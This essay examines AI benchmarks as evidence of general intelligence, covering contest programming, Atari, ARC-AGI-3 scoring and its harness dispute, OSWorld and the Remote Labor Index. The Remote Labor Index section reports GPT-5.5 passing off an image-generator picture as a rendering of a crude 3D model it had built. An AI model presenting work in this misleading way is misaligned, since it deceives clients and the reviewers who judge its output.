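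The effect was also large at the 2024 IOI. o1-ioi scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, and 362 points, just above the gold medal line, with 10,000. The higher score isn't comparable with a human result, because the system used the hidden tests to find out which of its programs worked.

Writing many programs is more defensible if the system itself has to choose which to submit. On one Codeforces problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and only six were correct. A random pick of ten would have included a correct program about 5% of the time, but o3's own ranking put a correct one first. Recognising a good solution among a thousand bad ones is an ability, and people also discard many ideas before they submit anything. But writing so many programs makes the result depend on how much computing the developer pays for. OpenAI's winning system at AtCoder also used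 a small harness to increase the computation spent on each problem.

Ginsburg's results show how much training and repeated attempts each contributed. A fairly small Nemotron model scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems. After training on 22,000 selected contest problems, it scored 291. Adding a procedure that repeatedly writes, tests and revises programs raised its score to 468, above the gold medal line of 438. The larger system that beat every human in 2026 was also built specially for the competition.

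If a small model can reach gold medal standard through practice on one kind of problem, a gold medal is weak evidence of general intelligence. OpenAI's ICPC result is better evidence because the company did not train those models for the event, but the contest still didn't test their other abilities.

### From contests to real software

Software maintenance is a natural test of whether contest skill carries over, because it also consists largely of writing code. Contest problems, however, are completely specified, and nobody has to read the program again once it passes. The human-written solutions in APPS average 18 lines. A professional often starts with a vague request and thousands of lines of other people's code, and has to avoid breaking features outside the request.

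The OpenAI paper reports results for the same models on contest problems and practical software work. By the Elo formula, o1 should finish above o1-preview in 92% of contests. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file software projects, o1 succeeded on its first attempt 64% of the time, only three percentage points more than o1-preview. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. Contest skill and practical skill rose together in these models, but at very different rates. Results from a handful of models from one company can't establish how well one skill predicts the other.

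More recent models do well on practical tasks too. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests models as assistants inside a programmer's code editor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 87.5% of tasks on its first attempt. GPT-5.2 completed 85% on its first attempt and 95% within five. The gap between performance in contests and in everyday programming has clearly narrowed, but the evidence comes from tests of everyday work. Even after the AtCoder finals, Understanding AI did not consider human programmers obsolete.

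## Learning unfamiliar games

Someone starting an unfamiliar video game may have to find out what the buttons do, what is dangerous and even what the aim is, whereas competitors in a contest know exactly what counts as a solution. This makes games a more direct test of learning than exams or contests, where it is hard to separate what a system works out from what it already knew.

### Atari and the professional tester

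For years the standard test was a few dozen games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program called DQN on 49 of them. DQN received only the picture and the score and learned by trial and error. The same design worked for many games, but each game needed a separately trained copy.

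Points in one game mean nothing in another, so the researchers converted each result into a human-normalised score:

100 × (AI − random) / (human − random),

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. Random play therefore gets 0 and the human gets 100. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalised score was

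100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 1,327.

Averages are as misleading here as for other jagged profiles, since 1,327 in one game and 0 in nine others comes to 133.

The human was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. DQN trained on the equivalent of 38 days of play per game. The formula doesn't account for how long either of them practised, so a score of 100 means only that the machine ended up about as good as the tester.

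Montezuma's Revenge, the game in the older Metaculus question, was one of DQN's complete failures. The tester averaged 4,367 points and DQN scored none. To earn the first points, the player has to reach a key by climbing down ladders, jumping to a rope and getting past a rolling skull. Most mistakes are fatal. A program that learns by trial and error repeats whatever earned points before, but random play almost never reaches the key, so the program has nothing to repeat. If the route took 20 correct choices in a row from four options each, random play would succeed about once in a trillion tries. The real odds are better, but random play fails for the same reason.

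Later systems got further because their designers rewarded novelty as well as points. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained one neural network to predict the output of another that never changes. The first network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar screens, so its error can serve as a reward for reaching somewhere new. Some of their runs found all 24 rooms. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues built Go-Explore, which records the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The first version returned by reloading a saved state of the game, which a person at the console cannot do. By 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human scores on all 57 games in the usual set.

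These programs needed an enormous amount of practice. The Metaculus limit of 100 hours, at 60 frames a second, comes to

100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames.

DQN used about nine times the limit in frames per game, and Burda's team used around two billion frames, about 90 times the limit. With the limit, the test measures how quickly a system learns a game rather than whether it can ever learn it.

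People have mostly tried general models on other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed and the card game Slay the Spire, and got through the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. All three let the player stop and think. A model that takes several seconds over each move can't dodge a rolling skull unless the organisers pause the game. The Metaculus wording, "the equivalent of" 100 hours of play, seems to allow pausing.

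A bigger problem for the Metaculus test is that maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge have been online for decades. A general model has probably been trained on some of them, so finding all 24 rooms would be weaker evidence of learning now than it was in 2018. Mollick's demonstration, which OpenAI also describes, partly avoids this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended, although that data presumably included plenty about the first Slay the Spire.

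### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, who proposed the developer-aware generalisation that Metaculus wanted for its annual event, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two students become equally good at chess, one after five lessons and the other after 500, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition.

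A test of this kind has to control what the test-taker knows beforehand. Chollet used only "core knowledge", the basic understanding of objects, shapes, physics and goal-directed behaviour that people develop very early. In his first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from the harder ARC-AGI-2.

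Both benchmarks kept their test puzzles private, but developers could still train models on the format. A model can generate thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3, given grids of bare numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the colours the ARC puzzles use, and the prompt had not mentioned them.

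### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or says how to win. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers. Most games have between six and ten levels. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

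The designers also wanted each game to differ from the others. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two games and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. Half of the private games are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize sends them to AI companies' servers when it tests commercial models. The other half are used only for its prize competition.

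The score compares the number of actions the AI takes with a human baseline. For each level that the AI completes,

level score = (human baseline / AI's actions)².

A system that matches the baseline scores 100%, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The foundation squares the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions to penalise systems that find a solution by trying everything. Without the square, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%.

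Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so an AI that fails only the last level can score at most 15/21, or 71%. An AI that beats the human baseline on one level can score up to 115% on that level, which offsets a weak score on another. The technical report's formula also squares the 1.15, which would allow about 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115% as the limit for a level. The discrepancy affects only an AI that beats the human baseline, and no game score can exceed 100% either way.

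### How 458 people did

To find the baseline, ARC Prize ran an unusually large study for an AI benchmark. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public, with varied jobs, incomes, ages and education levels, who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. Nobody told them that the study had anything to do with AI. They got one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. The technical report lists 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, so the two documents probably cover slightly different sets of sessions.

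The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but in the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of those games, most people who tried did not finish.

The two figures are compatible because they describe different things. "100%" means that for every game at least two people, out of ten or so, completed all the levels on their first attempt. They didn't have to be the same two people each time, and nobody played all 135 games. ARC Prize also sent back or dropped candidates that fewer than two people finished, so the claim is partly a result of how it chose the games. If each player has a 20% chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten will finish is

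1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%.

A game that defeats four people in five would therefore pass the filter more often than not.

Players can learn much of a game without finishing it. In the public game labelled bp35, only two of 14 people finished, but at least ten completed six or more of the nine levels. The pay may also have encouraged people to give up early, because another game paid as much as the one they were stuck on. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but a sensible participant might still have moved on from a hard one. The 42% is probably a little lower than the same people could have achieved with a strong reason to persist.

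### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026 the baseline became the median player's number of actions. One reason ARC Prize gave was luck. In at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice, and a wrong guess put the lowest number of actions out of reach, so a strict baseline gave unlucky players a low score.

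The change can make a big difference to a level. Suppose the second-best player took 20 actions, the median player took 40 and an AI also took 40. Under the old rule the AI's score was

(20 / 40)² = 25%,

and under the new rule it is

(40 / 40)² = 100%.

The AI has not played any better. Under the old rule, the median player would also have scored 25%, so "human level" was well above a typical successful player's performance.

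The change raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point, according to ARC Prize. Models were completing very few levels at the time, and a new baseline can't raise the score on a level the model never finishes. And where only a few people had completed a level, the baseline moved by one place or not at all.

The new baseline is still higher than the word "median" implies, because ARC Prize takes the median only among people who completed the level. If four of ten players complete it, the third-fastest sets the baseline. That player did better than the one who finished more slowly and the six who never finished, which is the 70th percentile of everyone who tried. If only two finish, the slower one sets the baseline, at the 80th percentile. If all ten finish, the sixth-fastest sets it, at the 40th. A score of 100% therefore represents a different human standard on different levels,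 even before allowing for the error in such small panels.

On the discussion site LessWrong, momom2 called the comparison between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", partly because the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed. The accusation of rigging goes too far, since the foundation published its rules and the individual attempts, but the two numbers were not on the same scale. OpenAI estimated from the published attempts that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. That is a much better figure to compare with an AI's score, and ARC Prize would avoid a lot of confusion by reporting one like it for every set of games.

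### From under 1% to nearly full marks

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the technical report's launch table, at 0.5%. The score was this low because the model failed to learn the games, not just because it played slowly. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and a level completed just within that limit earns (1/5)², or 4%. A model that completed every level would therefore have scored at least 4%.

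ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the models were failing that spring. They often identified what a button did without working out its purpose. In one game, Opus 4.7 recognized that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. The models also confused new games with familiar ones, such as when GPT-5.5 treated a key-matching game as Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

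Models sometimes completed a level with a wrong theory of the game's rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions based on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing shapes into place, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, so scores from before that change may not be strictly comparable with later ones.

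ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. The table combines these results with those in ARC Prize's *Results* and figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. All the scores are for the semi-private games.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
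|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't list which harness produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably Anthropic's memory features, since the model's standard score is 81.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

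With OpenAI's memory features on and reasoning effort at its maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually takes about as many actions as a person does. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra also kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

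Astra cost much more than the people it beat. The standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. These costs don't affect the score, because the benchmark measures efficiency only in actions.

### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses keep different amounts of the model's earlier work. Astra reasons privately before it answers. The standard harness discards this reasoning after every action and keeps only the model's visible replies. In the version that OpenAI criticised in July, it also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and summarises older material when space runs out.

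OpenAI argued that the standard harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game afresh at every move. When OpenAI turned on two memory settings it uses in its products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%, which would put the model's new score fairly close to a typical person's.

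ARC Prize had good reason to keep the harness minimal, because a more elaborate one can contain its designers' understanding of the games, and the score then measures that understanding. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game and left it at 0% on another. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize built a harness that replays human moves. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3% on the public games.

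Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support the idea that memory was the obstacle. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with private reasoning turned off. It may have scored higher without private reasoning because it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with private reasoning off.

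The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the testers in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. If a person lost that memory at every turn and played badly, no one would call them unintelligent. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because each gets the same interface. It also tests a useful skill, which is whether a model can identify which of its thoughts it will need later. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage under these conditions, but it never required this of its human participants.

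The comparison that attracted the most attention unfairly set scores from two different harnesses side by side. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and explained the different harness in a footnote. The news site TNW repeated the comparison, but its later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in two months.

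### Practice on similar games

Some of that rise may come from practice. Developers can invent any number of games in the style of the 25 public ones and train a model on them, as they could with the earlier grid puzzles. OpenAI says that its harness settings do not target ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't cover the model's training data. ARC Prize tries to detect such practice by comparing scores on the public and private games, but it gives conflicting accounts of which are harder. In its technical report, it calls the private games significantly more difficult, while in its testing policy it says that the public games are harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, 13.3% against 7.8%, which fits the technical report.

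Building a system specifically for the benchmark can raise its score a great deal. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning entry used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.6% when language models could hardly play. The 2026 competition was for programs that run offline, without help from a commercial model. Tufa Labs, a research company, won it with 72.6%, according to Faisal. Such a score from a specialised system is weak evidence of general intelligence, as was the score of the small Nemotron model trained on contest problems.

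Chollet's definition measures skill gained relative to prior knowledge and experience, so practice matters. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience inside the game. A model that has seen a million puzzle games in training and a person who has seen a few dozen both start level one with a count of zero. The designers try to even this out by making every game new, and people also bring a lifetime of experience. Still, the score measures how efficiently a finished system learns one more game and leaves out what it took to make the system that good.

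### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president suggested Astra might come to be seen as the first AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. TNW quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

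The foundation's main reason is that the games are a narrow sample of the skills people can learn. They have fixed rules, a definite way to win and no element of chance, and they all use the same small grid and handful of controls. A new job or an unfamiliar city is much messier. ARC Prize had also said at launch, before Astra succeeded, that full marks would not prove AGI, so its position is consistent. But this makes the benchmark useful mainly for showing that a system lacks something, as it clearly does if it cannot learn games that ordinary people finish in eight minutes. A system that learns them may still lack other abilities.

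The foundation was less careful in the spring, when it published the human data, wrote that "We do not yet have AGI" and called the dataset "the receipt". If a gap between people and machines on these games was evidence that AGI had not arrived, closing the gap removes that evidence but doesn't prove that AGI has arrived. Faisal reports that ARC Prize now plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. A human baseline for those tasks may be harder to collect, since few people come up with a new idea in a 90-minute session.

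## Doing ordinary work on a computer

Office work requires a far wider range of skills than small grid games do, and much of it is done through the same screen, mouse and keyboard. A system that can use these can in principle keep accounts, edit a film, answer customers' emails or fill in a visa application, without a special connection to each program. Computer use is therefore probably the broadest test that needs no robot. It covers the part of Nilsson's employment test that people do at a desk.

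Some people now define AGI by the work it can do on a computer. In the newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick uses the term for an AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He acknowledges that this leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### From screenshot to score

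*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind. One of its tasks is to delete the cookies that Amazon left in the Chrome browser. The agent (a model together with its harness) receives this instruction and a screenshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after each run. It replies with a line of code that means, for example, "click at the point 300, 540". The virtual machine performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, perhaps with a menu open. The agent might then open the settings, find the privacy page, search for Amazon and delete what it finds. When the agent reports that it has finished, a script checks whether any Amazon cookies remain in the browser.

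The script checks only the result, so the agent can use any menu or shortcut that works. This kind of marking is easy to run but takes a lot of work to prepare. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the benchmark, which includes 134 different checking functions.

OSWorld has 369 tasks, of which 268 involve one program, such as a spreadsheet or an image editor, and 101 involve several. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because they require a feature that doesn't exist, and the correct response is to declare failure. An agent that declared failure immediately on every task would therefore score

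30 / 369 = 8.1%.

In 2024 the best model working from screenshots alone scored 5.8%. The highest score with any type of input was 12.24%, by GPT-4 using a text description of the screen.

The human testers were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not used the programs or seen the tasks before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds each. An office worker who uses a spreadsheet every day should beat them on the spreadsheet tasks, but many adults would probably do worse than computer science students overall. The 72% is an average for the group, so it doesn't show what percentile an AI with a given score would reach.

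Models passed that average within about two years. DevStyler reports that on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% and its GPT-5.4 75.0%. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent of any kind at 90.2%. The comparison is approximate because the students did the original tasks rather than the corrected ones, but the corrections alone are unlikely to explain a lead of 14 points or more.

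### Longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0

Two-minute tasks don't much resemble a job. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, describes a successor benchmark with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads the company's guidelines to find the right account codes, takes the amounts from receipts in an email account, matches them with charges at the bank, and looks up the employee's details in an old claim. Meanwhile, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask a simulated user about it before submitting the form.

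Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether a field contains the right amount. As Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains, the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes, whereas full completion counts only the tasks in which it passes all of them. The two can be far apart. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, its chance of completing the task would be

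0.95²⁷ = 25%.

Real mistakes cluster in particular tasks. For a partial score of 78%, the same formula gives a completion rate of about 0.1%. But the best run listed in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, by Claude Opus 5, fully completed 44.33% of tasks with a partial score of 77.67%. The model evidently got many tasks entirely right and did badly on others.

At launch in June 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, with full completion of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. An attempt cost about $72 on average, so each completed task cost about

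$72 / 0.206 = $350.

XLANG Lab reports how long people took on the tasks but not how often they succeeded. Two people worked through each task to check that it was possible, and the lab removed tasks that were still infeasible or ambiguous. These checks show that people can do the tasks, but not how often a typical office worker would get every checkpoint right on the first attempt.

### Two figures of 72%

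In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score measures something different from the students' nearly identical score on the original OSWorld. The AGI Society lists it simply as "72.6% on OSWorld 2.0", so a reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that Astra had just reached human level.

| | Students, 72.36% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
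| Benchmark | Original OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0, the tasks that work without internet access |
| Typical time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours (all OSWorld 2.0 tasks) |
| What the percentage counts | Tasks completed correctly | Average share of checkpoints passed |

Astra would very probably beat the students on the original tasks, since the older Claude Fable 5 scored 86% on them. Students who had never used the software might well do worse than Astra on the new tasks, but nobody has published that comparison.

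OpenAI's announcement doesn't give Astra's full-completion rate. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, runs with partial scores between 68.9% and 73.1% mostly had full-completion rates between 33% and 39%, so Astra's was probably near that range. This estimate is rough because runs of the same model can differ a good deal. Snorkel AI lists two runs of Claude Opus 5 at the same maximum effort, one with 44.33% full completion and the other with 31.43%, and doesn't explain the gap.

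### Why agents fail at long jobs

XLANG Lab found that agents failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code. In the expenses task, an agent could read the rules and check the bank charges, yet still submit a form with wrong or missing details. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes.

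That weakness had appeared earlier in much simpler tasks. In 2025 Fernando Perez-Cruz and Hyun Song Shin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had AI agents play Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The agents performed unevenly and learned poorly from their errors. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models now learn from failed moves in a short game, so Wordle should no longer be very difficult for them. But the models that XLANG Lab tested in 2026 still struggled to notice a mistake made two hundred steps earlier.

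Agents also fail at some tasks that people find easy. Of the tasks that a skilled person could do in under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the models too. In a booking task, an advertisement drifts around the screen, and by the time the agent has chosen where to click from a screenshot, the close button has moved.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for instance by using the browser's programming tools to extract an application's internal data. This can be efficient, but many programs don't offer such a shortcut, so a good score is weaker evidence that an agent can use any program a person can.

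### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Developers can tune their models to any published set of tasks, however long the tasks are. In January 2026, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, proposed a test whose tasks are not revealed beforehand (Ng, 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with an internet connection, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

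This test keeps the best feature of Turing's game, that the judge can try anything, but doesn't require the system to imitate a person. A developer who doesn't know whether the job will be answering phones or preparing tax returns has to build a system that can do both. The training period means it also tests learning, which most work benchmarks don't. Call centre work involves dealing with people, which Mollick's definition leaves out.

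Ng doesn't specify, though, how many jobs the AI must do, how many judges there should be or how skilled the human has to be. An AI that passed the test as a call-centre operator would have shown only that it could do that job. Judges who know which subject is the machine might also mark it more harshly or more kindly. Hiding its identity on a phone call would bring back some of the imitation that Ng wanted to remove, so it would be better to have someone else mark the finished work wherever possible.

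A thorough version would be expensive. If the organisers chose ten jobs lasting three days each and tested five professionals on every job, the professionals alone would need

10 × 3 × 5 = 150 working days.

The organisers would also have to pay the judges who design the jobs, give the training and assess the results, and they would need new jobs for the next round. Ng described a competition only as a possibility, and no well-known trial has followed.

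The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on a smaller scale. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the marking criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, none of which met the standard for an employee. These results are good evidence about one employer's work, but Epoch chose and marked the tasks itself, and a small research organisation is not a typical workplace.

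### Comparison with paid professionals

OpenAI's GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's across 44 occupations. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. DevStyler reports scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

Counting ties in the model's favour means that equal quality earns more than 50%. If two equally good workers tie in a share *t* of comparisons, each wins half of the rest, so the rate of wins or ties is

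*t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2.

With ties in 20% of comparisons, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score 60%. Such an AI would score 83%, as GPT-5.4 did, only if two-thirds of the comparisons were ties, which seems unlikely.

Some newer results come from GDPval-AA, which gives models Elo ratings instead. Claude Opus 5 has a rating of 1,861 on the benchmark's second version, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Under the Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead would be expected to win about 64% of comparisons with the other model. This lead doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

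Agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how the test works. The 240 projects come from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and the median price was $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

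By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this improvement comes from the test conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had $150 and up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its work until the work was satisfactory or the money ran out. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models, which would probably do better.

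In one project, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models' attempts but still looked unprofessional up close. In another, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture, made with an image generator, that didn't show the 3D model.

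A reviewer has to open the 3D file to catch that trick, which is one reason the index still relies on people. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human reviewers about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share the human reviewers passed, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

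### Two more benchmarks

Agents' Last Exam has over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents work with real software on Windows and Linux, and graders compare the files the agents produce with hidden reference answers. XLANG Lab reports that only 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so agents can do much of the exam by typing commands.

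OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on this exam, compared with 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Aggregate Digest (2026), a July newsletter, listed what is apparently the same Sol model at 30.6%. On version 1.1 of the exam, Snorkel AI lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, just ahead of Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. OpenAI's models are very unlikely to have got worse at office work over the autumn, so the versions or test conditions must differ, and only scores from the same list are worth comparing.

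Astra also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI classes the benchmark as a test of professional work but doesn't describe its tasks. OpenAI's score improved greatly from one model to the next, but these results can't be compared with any human standard.

### Why the same model gets 86% and 16%

Differences between models explain surprisingly little of the spread in these scores. The table follows two models across several tests.

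| Test | What earns credit | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | A short task completed correctly | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Each checkpoint passed in a long task | 54.8% | |
| Agents' Last Exam (OpenAI's figure) | Work that agrees with a hidden reference | | 48.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | A long task with every checkpoint passed | 20.6% | |
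| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a paid freelancer's | 8.3% | 15.8% |

Opus 4.8's two scores on OSWorld 2.0 come from the same run, but the score without partial credit is less than half the score with it. Partial credit is better for tracking progress. Strict grading can better reflect how useful the work is, because someone who has to find and fix one wrong field in an expenses claim may save little time by delegating it.

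The effect of length is less clear. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as tasks take people longer. The results may differ because a longer OSWorld task gives an agent more chances to fail a checkpoint, while the index's reviewers judge the work as a whole. The kind of work also matters. Models can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

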